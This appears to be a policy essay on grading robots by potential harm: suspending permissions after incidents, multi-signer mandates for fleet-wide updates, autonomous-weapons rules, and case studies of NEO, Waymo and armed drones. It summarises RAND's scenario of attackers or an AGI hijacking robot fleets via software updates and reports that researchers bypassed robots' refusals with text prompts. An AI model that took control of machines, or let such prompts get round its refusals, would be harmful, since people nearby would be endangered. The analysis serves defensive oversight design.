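A recent Illinois law, SB 315, requires outside audits of the AI developers it covers. But the law applies to AI models, not robots. Even a good audit of the company that trained a humanoid's model wouldn't show whether a warehouse maintains the humanoid's brakes or records its near misses.

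### When should a machine lose its permission?

The illustrative ladder grades machines by the harm they could do, so an accident should never move a machine down it. If a Step 1 arm breaks somebody's wrist, it belongs at Step 2 or higher, with stricter requirements. The arm should also lose its permission to work, or any rating based on evidence that the accident has contradicted.

Changes can have the same effect without an accident, because old evidence may no longer apply. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* counts changes in calibration and human behaviour among them, as well as new software and tools. Assessors can't repeat a full assessment every time, so the response should match what changed. These rules are one possibility:

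| Event | Immediate response | What restores permission |
|---|---|---|
| A serious injury, or a near miss that could have caused one | Stop every machine with the same fault from doing that task | The cause, a tested repair and an outside review |
| Repeated dangerous behaviour without injury | Keep the machines away from the places or times where it happens | Enough clean encounters, counted by an outsider |
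| An update that could affect safety | Keep the old version, or limit speed and tasks if the old one is dangerous | New tests of everything the update could affect |
| A new tool, load or workplace | Stop the new use and grade its worst possible harm | The evidence required for the new grade |
| Missing logs or a misleading report | Suspend the operator's permission | Complete records and an explanation |

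The first rule applies to the whole fleet because machines with the same software share its faults. The DMV's conditions for Cruise are a useful model for restoring permission to operate. Cruise had to explain what caused the crash, show how it had tested its changes, update its analysis of hazards to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and explain why it hadn't initially shared complete data.

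The second rule would have suited the school-bus cases. If Waymo's cars had been illegally passing one stopped bus in 1,000 (an invented rate), about 3,000 encounters without a violation would be good evidence that the repair had reduced that rate. A fleet that meets thousands of school buses a week could collect that evidence quickly, on a closed course or with a safety driver if necessary. The bus cameras would have to record the cars that waited as well as those that drove past.

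Strict rules also give operators a reason to hide incidents, so the expected penalty for hiding one has to be larger than the loss from reporting it. If regulators discover only half of all concealed incidents, the penalty must be more than twice that loss.

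## Who must agree before a system that could harm many people may act?

Suspending a fleet after a serious accident can only protect people from later accidents. If the first accident could kill hundreds, somebody has to decide beforehand whether the system may act, and the company or army that wants to use it shouldn't decide alone. Step 4 of the illustrative ladder therefore requires a multi-party mandate, a permission that several independent parties must grant.

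Robots could harm many people in three ways. A single machine, such as a driverless petrol tanker or a large drone above a stadium, may carry enough energy or a dangerous enough load to do so. A weapon may attack the wrong people, or keep attacking after it should have stopped. A fleet of ordinary robots, each able to hurt only one or two people, may fail or obey a malicious command at the same time. The danger from a fleet is the easiest to overlook, because every robot may have passed its own assessment.

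### A million ordinary robots

Suppose a household robot fails dangerously once in ten million hours on average, which is on the border between performance levels d and e. If a million of these robots each work 5,000 hours a year, the fleet has

10⁻⁷ × 1,000,000 × 5,000 = 500 dangerous failures a year

If the failures had separate causes, there would be one or two a day, spread over many towns. Hospitals could treat the injured, and the maker could study the early cases and correct the fault in the other robots.

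A faulty software update could cause more than a year's worth of failures in an hour. If each robot works 5,000 hours a year, spread evenly around the clock, about 570,000 of them are working at any moment. An update that made one in 1,000 of those fail dangerously in the first hour would cause 570 failures, and one that affected them all would cause 570,000. The original failure rate doesn't account for this because it is based on robots failing independently. The same problem, called common-cause failure, occurs within one machine when a single fault defeats two sensors.

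A household robot should not need several signatures each time it unloads a dishwasher. The greater danger comes from whatever can command all the robots at once, usually the maker's update server. A sensible scheme would assign each robot a step based on the worst accident it could cause on its own, and put fleet-wide updates and commands at Step 4.

An easier precaution is to send each update to a few robots first. If 1,000 robots receive an update with a fault that causes one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours of work, there should be about 14 failures on the first day, and the maker can stop the release. But a fault that causes one failure per 100,000 hours would probably go unnoticed that day, and across the whole fleet it would cause 50,000 failures a year. A trial release also gives little protection against an attacker, who can write code that stays inactive until a set date.

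### RAND's hijacked robots

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, consider what an attacker could do with robots that other people have bought. The paper, from the American research organisation RAND, excludes robots that states build for war. In its most detailed scenario, an attacker targets the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked robots, vehicles and drones put explosives on the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby. Driverless vehicles block the highways and keep out emergency services, while driverless locomotives block the railway. The attack endangers a million people who live or work in the area and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs could be slow if robots have already replaced many of the people who knew how to do them.

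In the scenario, an attacker could use a software update to turn millions of existing robots into an army. Vermeer and colleagues expect the danger to grow if developers create artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Such a system might find a weakness that many robots share and then direct each robot intelligently. A hacked humanoid is much more dangerous than a hacked robot vacuum because its mobility and dexterity help an attacker as much as an owner.

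The paper's proposals include these:

- Makers should give a robot only the hardware and software its job requires, and justify any extra capability.
- Robots should accept updates only at authorised wired charging stations, and wireless commands only from authorised sources.
- AGI should not run a robot's controls, or write or install its control software without direct human authorisation.
- A malfunctioning robot should avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, then go somewhere safe to wait for repair.
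- Governments should ban armed general-purpose robots with AGI from civilian use, and create institutions to oversee advanced robots before the designs become hard to change.

Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions would have economic costs, that inspectors would struggle to enforce them across so many machines, and that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive.

The paper relies on reasoning and market projections, and includes no robot tests or incident data. Some parts of its scenario are easier to believe than others. The San Francisco power cut showed that one event can stop hundreds of driverless cars without an attack, and that a few of them can delay firefighters. There is no similar evidence for the explosives, which somebody would have to obtain and load onto the robots because a software update can't do that. The scenario is therefore a good reason to protect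 the update system, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is.

Wired updates would prevent an attacker from reprogramming a robot over the air while it works. They wouldn't stop a bad update sent from the maker's own server, because most robots would download it the next time they charged. None of the paper's example policies requires more than one person to authorise a command to the whole fleet.

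### What goes into a mandate

A mandate must specify who grants permission, exactly what they permit, how long the permission lasts and how they can withdraw it. The table gives an example for the million household robots.

| Part of the mandate | Example |
|---|---|
| Signers | Any three of the maker's safety chief, a notified body, a product-safety regulator, a national cybersecurity agency and an independent test laboratory |
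| Purpose | Install one particular version of the software on one model of robot |
| Limits | No more than 10,000 robots a day in the first week |
| Duration | 120 days, after which any robot without the update keeps its old software |
| Withdrawal | Any one signer can pause the update for two days, and any three can cancel it |

The robots can check the permission with digital signatures. Each signer keeps a secret key, and every robot stores the matching public keys. A signature is valid only for the exact file that the signer approved, so changing even one line of an update invalidates every signature. The check should run on a simple controller that the learned model can't alter. Replacing a signer must require at least as many signatures as an update does, or an attacker could first replace signers with accomplices who would then approve the update.

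Withdrawing permission should be easier than granting it, but one hostile signer shouldn't be able to disable the fleet. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of controlling each of the five signers, the attacker has a 23 percent chance of controlling at least one, so a single signer in the example can only pause the update. Even a pause could do harm if the update repairs an urgent fault.

A withdrawal of permission won't reach a robot that has lost its network connection, so the mandate needs to expire by itself. For a continuing activity, such as the tanker's deliveries, a 24-hour mandate would limit the delay before a withdrawal takes effect to one day, but it would need daily renewal. The signers must also decide what the machine does when permission ends, because a tanker shouldn't stop in a tunnel and a drone needs a place to land.

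### Three signatures out of five

Suppose an attacker manages to bribe, deceive or hack each signer with probability 0.05, independently of the others. An attacker who needs three of the five succeeds with probability

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The three terms are the chances of controlling exactly three, four and five signers. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four signers out of five. The result is about 1/43 of the 0.05 chance of controlling a single signer.

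The same formula shows how often honest signers can approve something. If each is available with probability 0.9, then at least three are available with probability

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

| Rule | Chance of wrongful approval | Chance that enough signers are available |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 0.05 | 90% |
| Two of two | 0.0025 | 81% |
| Three of five | 0.0012 | 99.1% |
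| Five of five | 0.0000003 | 59% |

Requiring three of five approvals allows fewer wrongful actions and blocks fewer legitimate requests than requiring two of two. Requiring all five makes wrongful approval extremely unlikely, but it would block two in five legitimate requests, including urgent repairs.

These figures hold only if the signers are independent. If three of them work for the robot's maker, an attacker who controls the company gets all three signatures. If the chance of that is 5 percent, wrongful approval is as likely as with a single signer. Availability also falls to 90 percent if the three are always absent together. If only two signers share an employer, the chance of wrongful approval is about 0.0073, six times the original figure.

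Signers from five organisations can still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same information. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the maker's test report is false in a way that convinces everyone. The chance of wrongful approval then rises to about 1.1 percent, nearly ten times as high, and adding signers who read the same report can't bring it below 1 percent. Signers should therefore check different evidence. For instance, one could repeat the tests, another could examine the code, and a third could look at incident records from outside the company. NHTSA found the omissions in Cruise's crash reports only because it watched the original video.

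### Two people and a nuclear missile

The American two-person rule for nuclear weapons is the best-known precedent. No one may be alone with a weapon, and each person must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground missile launch centre, two officers must turn their switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to operate both.

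The two-person rule protects well against one officer who is disturbed, careless or disloyal. It gives much less protection against a convincing false order, because both officers receive the same message and have trained to obey such orders. The rule applies only to the people who handle the weapons and carry out orders. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, although officers check that the order is authentic.

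In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement usefully rules out leaving that decision to AI, but it provides for no inspections or penalties. It also requires only human control, so one leader acting alone would satisfy it. A leader with a few minutes to decide might still depend on an AI system's warning of an attack. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that security experts from both countries still want guardrails on military AI, including its use with nuclear weapons.

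### Three officials and an autonomous weapon

US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is closer to a mandate for robots. It covers weapons that, once active, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), senior officials must review such a weapon before its development and deployment unless it is exempt. Exemptions cover some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

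Three officials have to approve the weapon before development and again before deployment. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. They bring different expertise, so one may notice a problem that the others miss.

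The three senior reviewers are much less independent than five separate organisations would be, because they all serve under the same defence secretary, who may badly want the weapon. They may also depend on the same evidence. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that a working group would gather the information for them and put the "paper package together". This saves time, but an error in the package could mislead everyone who signs.

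Outsiders can't tell how well the process works or how often the Pentagon uses it. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had qualified for review, or the Pentagon had waived the requirement. The Pentagon had still disclosed little about the process by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Since December 2025, US law has required the Pentagon to report any waiver to the defence committees of Congress within 30 days. The notice must give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, according to AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

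On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by late November, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a US senator, expressed concern that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

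Congress may set its own rules. A Senate committee has approved fairly detailed ones, while a House version leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It was uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the next version should cover both weapons and the software that commands them. The software that assigns targets to drones may soon make the decision to attack, though people still tend to picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile. This is the military version of the fleet problem, because a review of one drone wouldn't reveal what the shared software might order a thousand of them to do.

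### The UN talks

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons or requires states to hold reviews like the Pentagon's. In November 2026, countries met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of the year.

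The talks ended early on 21 November without that commitment. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, the countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which may or may not be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Russia also drew out the negotiations, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites the Guardian. Ukraine, which uses drones heavily in its defence, was among the countries willing to accept a binding agreement.

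The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that it fell short of what Guterres wanted. Campaigners, who had heard a similar promise before, were more critical. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported in December 2021 that the previous review conference had also failed to agree on restrictions and had sent the subject back to an expert group.

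The convention decides by consensus, which works like a mandate that needs signatures from all 128 members. Even if each country independently had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, all of them would agree only 28 percent of the time. Governments influence one another, so this figure is only an illustration, but it shows why new restrictions are so hard to adopt under a rule that protects every member's interests.

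### Is there time to ask?

A missile that travels at 300 metres per second and appears 9 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds. Three officials can't assess it and sign off in that time. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the US military's revised targeting doctrine says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

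The signers can deal with much of this problem by giving permission in advance. They might allow a ship's defences to shoot down incoming missiles within 10 kilometres for the next 12 hours, and nothing else. Nobody then has to sign during the attack, and a crew member can still switch the system off. This works well for missiles, which are fast and easy to distinguish from most other things in the sky, but badly for attacks on people, because the machine would have to recognise civilians and surrendering soldiers, and advance permission doesn't make it more reliable at doing so.

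Commanders also need new equipment quickly. In September 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo to speed up approval of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* says officials should complete legal reviews of such weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and commanders should consider the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapons. Where tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials will grant interim or time-limited approvals.

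Deadlines and expiry dates would suit a multi-party mandate well. But the memo also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. If approvals don't need one too, a busy official has an incentive to approve. A fairer rule would require a short written explanation for both approvals and rejections.

### When signing becomes a habit

People who approve a hundred sound requests may stop reading the next one carefully, and the three-of-five rule is sensitive to this. If each signer's chance of approving a bad request rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the chance that at least three approve it rises from 0.0012 to 0.058, about 50 times as high. If each signer's chance rises to 0.5, the group approves half of all bad requests. The result could be even worse in practice, because each signer may assume that the others have checked.

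The Pentagon's experience with its broader AI principles is some cause for concern, because it shows that a department can endorse a safeguard without providing the staff to carry it out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from 10 of more than 300 military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The group that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. The survey was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles are guidance, so this doesn't show that officials neglect weapon reviews under Directive 3000.09.

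A regulator can keep signers attentive by rarely asking for their approval, which is another reason to require mandates for fleet-wide updates but not for household chores. It can also send signers test requests that contain deliberate faults. By the 3/n rule, a signer who rejects 60 such requests in a row probably misses fewer than 5 percent of similar faults, the figure assumed in the three-of-five calculation. A signer who approves several of these requests should be replaced.

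### States that refuse

A mandate can't restrain a government that won't accept one, and a country that waits for signatures may fall behind an enemy that doesn't wait. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. But the same paper says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, so it is unclear how far ahead Russia is. CSIS wants the United States to gain experience through its own training and exercises. A mandate could allow this under much lighter requirements, since a trial on a closed range puts few people at risk.

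Countries also have reasons to control their own weapons whatever their enemies do, since a drone swarm with a faulty update may attack the army that launched it. States that want a treaty could agree on one outside the UN convention and then put pressure on the others, as campaigners suggested in 2021 after the earlier talks failed. Stern notes that this approach largely worked for anti-personnel mines. It would probably work less well for autonomous weapons, because the countries most opposed to binding rules are among those developing the weapons, and an inspector can't easily see whether a drone's software lets it choose its own targets.

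A country can regulate civilian fleets without a treaty by setting conditions for every robot sold there. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that foreign makers might have to meet safety and security standards first, and they worry particularly about dependence on Chinese suppliers. A country with that concern could require robots to reject any fleet-wide update not signed by the maker and two assessors the country trusts. A foreign government that controlled the maker would then still need both assessors' signatures. Before sale, an outside assessor would still have to examine the controller that checks the signatures, in case the maker had built in a way around the check.

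## How would real machines be graded, and where does grading fail?

Few machines need several independent signatures before they may act. The table applies the illustrative ladder to five cases, and only one belongs entirely at Step 4. The figures for NEO, a home humanoid, come from its maker. The arm is the sock sorter from earlier examples, and the masses and speeds of the taxis and drones are assumptions.

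| Machine | Mass | Top speed | People exposed | Worst credible harm | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving policy in a simulator | None | None | Nobody | None | 0 |
| Sock-sorting arm | 3 kg of moving parts | 0.5 m/s | One or two people at a table | A bruise | 1 |
| NEO | 30 kg | 6.2 m/s running, 8 m/s at the hands | A household and its guests | Death of a small child | 3 |
| Waymo's robotaxis | About 2 tonnes each | About 29 m/s (65 mph) | Passengers and other road users around some 4,000 cars | A few deaths from one car, many from a shared fault | 3 for a car, 4 for fleet-wide updates |
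| 20 armed drones | 10 kg each, including 2 kg of explosive | 30 m/s | Everyone within range | Many deaths | 4 |

### The simulated policy and the light arm

Step 0 requires only that the simulated policy stay in the simulator. That grade stops applying when somebody loads the policy onto a real truck, and a good record in simulation doesn't qualify the truck for a lower step.

The sock arm's weak motors provide most of the protection that Step 1 requires. The arm still needs a way to keep heads out of its path, a measurement of how hard it presses on a trapped hand, and a gripper too shallow to hold a knife.

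### A home humanoid

The American company 1X makes the robot NEO for ordinary households. 1X (2026) says that customers reserved its entire first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days. It planned to deliver the first ones in 2026.

According to the specification page, 1X's *NEO*, the robot is 5 feet 6 inches (1.68 metres) tall, can lift 154 pounds (70 kilograms) and can carry 55 pounds (25 kilograms). It has a soft body, covered joints and light arms moved by tendons. 1X also gives a score below 250 on the head injury criterion (HIC), a measure from car crash tests. For a steady acceleration, the score is

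HIC = a²·⁵ × T

where a is the acceleration in multiples of gravity and T is its duration in seconds. An acceleration of 49 times gravity for 15 milliseconds gives a score of about 250. American crash tests allow up to 700, so 250 is a fairly good result, but that blow would still take a head from rest to about 26 kilometres per hour. 1X doesn't say how fast the robot was moving or which part of it struck the head.

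The contact limits for factory robots, which don't officially apply in homes, are much stricter because they are based on pain. If NEO's hand has an effective mass of 2 kilograms (a guess), the formula would allow it to hit a face at about 0.2 metres per second, a fortieth of its top speed. Padding couldn't make the top speed acceptable, because padding that behaved like a spring would have to compress by more than a metre.

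NEO also sometimes falls over, according to Fortune (2025). The magazine reported that a remote operator controlled the robot for every task in a Wall Street Journal reporter's test. If NEO's centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, a fall releases about 265 joules, and more on a staircase. The fall could kill a toddler underneath, which puts NEO at Step 3.

NEO meets the lower steps only in part. Its soft body helps with Step 1, but the specification doesn't list a reduced speed limit for when people are near. For Step 2, 1X offers "Expert Mode", in which an employee guides the robot through unfamiliar chores, but only at times the owner has scheduled. Nobody is watching for the rest of the day. The robot sees through two cameras of the same type, so darkness would affect both. The specification lists no outside certification or audit, which Step 3 would require.

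### A robotaxi fleet

At 65 miles per hour, a 2-tonne taxi has about 840,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than the 7.5-tonne delivery truck has at town speed. It could kill its passengers, the people in another car or several road workers. The ladder doesn't define how many deaths count as "many", but if the threshold is ten, a single taxi is at Step 3.

The fleet as a whole is different, because the same fault can be in every car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of such a fault. On two days in April 2026, six of its cars drove past closure signs into freeway roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles, all of which it estimated had the fault.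 It finished updating them on 29 June.

Another 2026 recall covered 3,791 vehicles that might slow down and then drive into floodwater on faster roads. NHTSA (2026) says Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it was developing a repair. This was sensible, because a company can restrict what its cars do much faster than it can correct their software.

Many people depend on such decisions. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September.

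Waymo's cars already have several kinds of sensor, remote assistance and state permits, and the company must report crashes to NHTSA. The cars lack regular independent audits and outside certification of the driving system. Waymo's own committees reviewed the roadworks fault, restricted driving and decided on the recall. Step 4 would require independent signers for an update to the whole fleet.

Waymo reports that in 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of a predicted 58. But the human figures exclude freeways, where the roadworks fault occurred. Quartz (2026) adds that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on mapped urban roads.

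### Armed drones

Mass and speed aren't enough to grade a machine. For a drone, an assessor also has to grade the load. A 10-kilogram drone flying at 30 metres per second has 4,500 joules of kinetic energy, but 2 kilograms of explosive can release about 8 million joules.

The ladder also fits weapons badly, because Step 4 includes Step 1's force limits, which would defeat a weapon's purpose. For the drones, limits on area, time and type of target would have to replace limits on force. A review like the Pentagon's could meet part of the Step 4 requirement by approving the type of weapon. A full mandate would also need signers outside the chain of command, and would cover one operation instead of every future use.

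### The same arm with a blade

A machine can move up the ladder without any change to its motors or software. Suppose the owner of the sock arm replaces its gripper with a blade to open parcels. The brief pressure limit for the breastbone is 240 newtons per square centimetre, so an edge that touches 0.01 square centimetres may press with only 2.4 newtons. With an effective mass of 1.5 kilograms for the arm, the contact formula gives

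v = 2.4 ÷ √(1.45 × 25,000) ≈ 0.013 m/s

The limit for the arm without the blade was about 1.5 metres per second. The formula doesn't really describe a cut, but it shows that the arm's normal speed is not acceptable with the blade.

If the blade can reach only hands and forearms, the worst realistic accident is a serious injury, so the arm moves to Step 2. If somebody could lean their neck into the blade's path, the arm moves to Step 3. A remote supervisor couldn't react in time to prevent a cut, so the redundant sensing required at Step 2 would have to stop the arm. The arm returns to Step 1 when the owner puts the shallow gripper back on.

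### Before or after safeguards?

NEO's grade would be lower if an assessor counted its software restrictions. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, 1X blocks cooking at launch and lets owners mark rooms the robot may not enter. An assessor who assumed these restrictions and the robot's balance never fail could place NEO at Step 2, where no outsider has to check the restrictions. The welding robot's fence raised the same problem.

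Suppose the maker claims that the cooking block fails once in 10,000 attempts, and the true figure is once in 100. The danger is 100 times as great as claimed, but the lower grade has removed the inspection that might have revealed it. A model's refusals deserve even less credit. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) reports that he and his colleagues bypassed several robots' refusals with text prompts alone.

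A safeguard can also create a hazard. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a safety controller that the company placed outside its humanoid robot, Digit. When the controller and the robot lost communication, the robot fell. Agility has since put a safety controller inside the robot and added a controlled stop, but it still uses barriers to separate every Digit in the field from workers. If an assessor had lowered Digit's grade because of the first controller, they might never have examined what happened when the connection failed.

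Machine-safety engineers have good reason to judge the harm a machine could do with its safeguards in place. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machine risks, designers first remove hazards through design, then add guards and other protection, and finally warn users about what remains. They judge whether the machine is safe enough by the remaining risk. A passenger lift without brakes could kill everyone inside, but people use lifts every day because the brakes are dependable. If lifts were graded as though they had no brakes, one with excellent brakes would rate no better than one with poor brakes, and the grade would give manufacturers no reason to improve them.

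The two approaches are compatible if they are used for different decisions. The harm a machine could do before safeguards are added should determine how closely outsiders examine it, and the remaining risk should determine whether people may use it. A lift, for example, would get a strict inspection because it could kill people, and would be allowed to carry passengers once its brakes passed.

Features built into the body can lower the grade itself. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) says of its wheeled humanoid AIR that "Safety comes from how it is built, not from software holding it back." The motors are in the torso, which keeps the arms light. An assessor can check this by weighing an arm, and a software fault can't change the weight. AIR should get credit for its light arms, but that credit can't cover the danger from a blade or a hot pan in its hand.

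Caputo and colleagues are more willing to let safeguards lower an AI system's tier, with reports or outside audits to verify the reduction. But they note that if attackers can remove or bypass the safeguards, an extremely capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier regardless of which safeguards its developer adds.

### Where should the lines be?

Makers will design machines to fall just below a threshold. Many countries' drone rules become stricter at 250 grams, and DJI, the largest drone maker, sells several models that weigh 249 grams. This is often what a regulator wants, since a lighter drone does less damage. It becomes a problem when the threshold is a poor measure of harm. The robot standard's lighter class, for example, limits each arm to 50 newtons, but a robot with two such arms could press on the same person with 100 newtons.

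Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers so that measurement errors don't put borderline systems in too low a tier. The buffers should be wider at higher tiers and where measurements are less certain. If speed tests can be wrong by 10 percent, a regulator might treat any arm above 225 millimetres per second as exceeding a limit of 250. Makers would then aim for 224, so a buffer corrects for poor measurement but doesn't stop them from designing to the limit. A better remedy is to let requirements rise gradually, as the contact formula does. Each extra kilogram lowers the permitted speed a little, so there is no threshold for makers to stay just under.

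Another objection is that severity is a guess when a new machine has no accident record. Part of NEO's grade is more than a guess, because anyone can calculate the energy of its fall. But assessors have to judge whether it might start a fatal fire, and two of them could put it at different steps. Where neither numbers nor harmful scenarios are workable, Caputo and colleagues recommend tiers based on capabilities. For a home robot, an assessor could ask whether it can climb stairs, carry a full pan or open a medicine cupboard. Assessors who still disagree should use the higher step until they have better evidence. Without the steps, whoever allowed NEO into homes would still have to guess how severe the harm could be, probably without writing the guess down.

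Small firms have a stronger complaint, because the cost of an examination doesn't depend on how many robots a firm sells. If an examination costs €100,000, a firm that sells 10,000 robots pays €10 for each, while one that sells 50 pays €2,000. But a robot from a small firm can do as much harm, so the firm needs cheaper ways to meet the same requirements. Public test centres and lower fees would help. Caputo and colleagues describe a "risk budget", under which a company may choose any measures that together reduce the risk to an accepted level. A small firm could then fit weaker motors instead of buying an expensive detection system. The alternative is a fixed list of measures, which Caputo and colleagues think may be better where regulators don't trust companies to weigh cost against risk.

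All three objections are reasons to improve the thresholds or make compliance cheaper, not to give up levels. Somebody still has to choose the thresholds. Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and public deliberation should decide how much risk society accepts, because companies would otherwise decide for everyone else. They suggest surveying the people affected, or studying the risks that people already accept. Engineers could then convert the accepted risk into limits on force or failure rates. A survey about home robots should include people who will never buy one, since they may visit someone who has.

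### Do levels suit general-purpose robots?

A grade based on a list of tasks would soon be out of date, because a learned model can take on new tasks faster than anyone can grade them. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports on Helix 2.5, a model from the humanoid maker Figure. Figure says its robots completed 56 percent of household trials, such as making beds, in 30 homes where they had no training. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9 percent, so the data raised the success rate about sixfold without any change to the robot's body.

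Barez argues that testing each movement doesn't help much, because a robot tilts a kettle the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. He recommends protection that works even when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that the arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. The zones should work well for most robots, but a sudden brake could make a humanoid fall.

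A regulator can keep a robot's grade stable by basing it on what the body could do in the place where it works. A new AI model then doesn't change NEO's step, because the grade already assumes that the robot may attempt anything within its strength and reach. But nearly every strong humanoid in a furnished home ends up at Step 3, whether it folds towels or cooks. The step determines who must inspect the robot, but almost nothing about which chores it may do. Tiers are therefore not a complete system of control, and the regulator also needs separate permissions for individual tasks. 1X could then unlock cooking, for instance, only after tests in real kitchens.

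Another complaint is that a ladder of harm ignores benefits. If Waymo's comparison is right, its cars have prevented about 55 serious crashes, and a rule that kept them off the road until they were faultless would have led to more deaths or serious injuries. Caputo and colleagues want regulators to consider benefits, but think a standard should concentrate on harm for now because the methods for comparing benefits with risks are too immature. That is too cautious for robotaxis, where the benefit and the harm are both measured in crashes. A regulator could leave the cars at Step 3 and still review them faster because they replace something more dangerous. The same caution is reasonable for a home robot, because nobody knows how to weigh hours of saved housework against a burn to a child.

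### Will companies keep to their levels?

Companies may relax voluntary levels when competitors move faster, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unconditional commitment in 2026. Caputo and colleagues expect this pressure to be worst for the most advanced systems, which also carry the most risk. Robot makers such as Waymo and 1X would face it too, because a pause of even a few months would disrupt their plans for rapid growth. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that Waymo wants five times as many cars within 14 months. 1X plans to expand from 10,000 robots a year to more than 100,000 by the end of 2027.

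Agility Robotics argues that safety supports growth because each safety milestone opens a new market. This is plausible in factories, where the customer has safety staff who can refuse a dangerous robot, but less so in homes, where buyers can't test a robot's safeguards and the person who gets hurt may be a guest.

Competition is therefore a strong argument against relying on levels that companies set for themselves, but a much weaker one against levels set by law. Caputo and colleagues warn that government mandates and outside auditors would make companies less likely to cut corners but wouldn't stop the practice entirely, and that companies may gain influence over both. Lawmakers also retreat, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI. But a retreat from a written level is easy to see, because anyone can compare the old text with the new.
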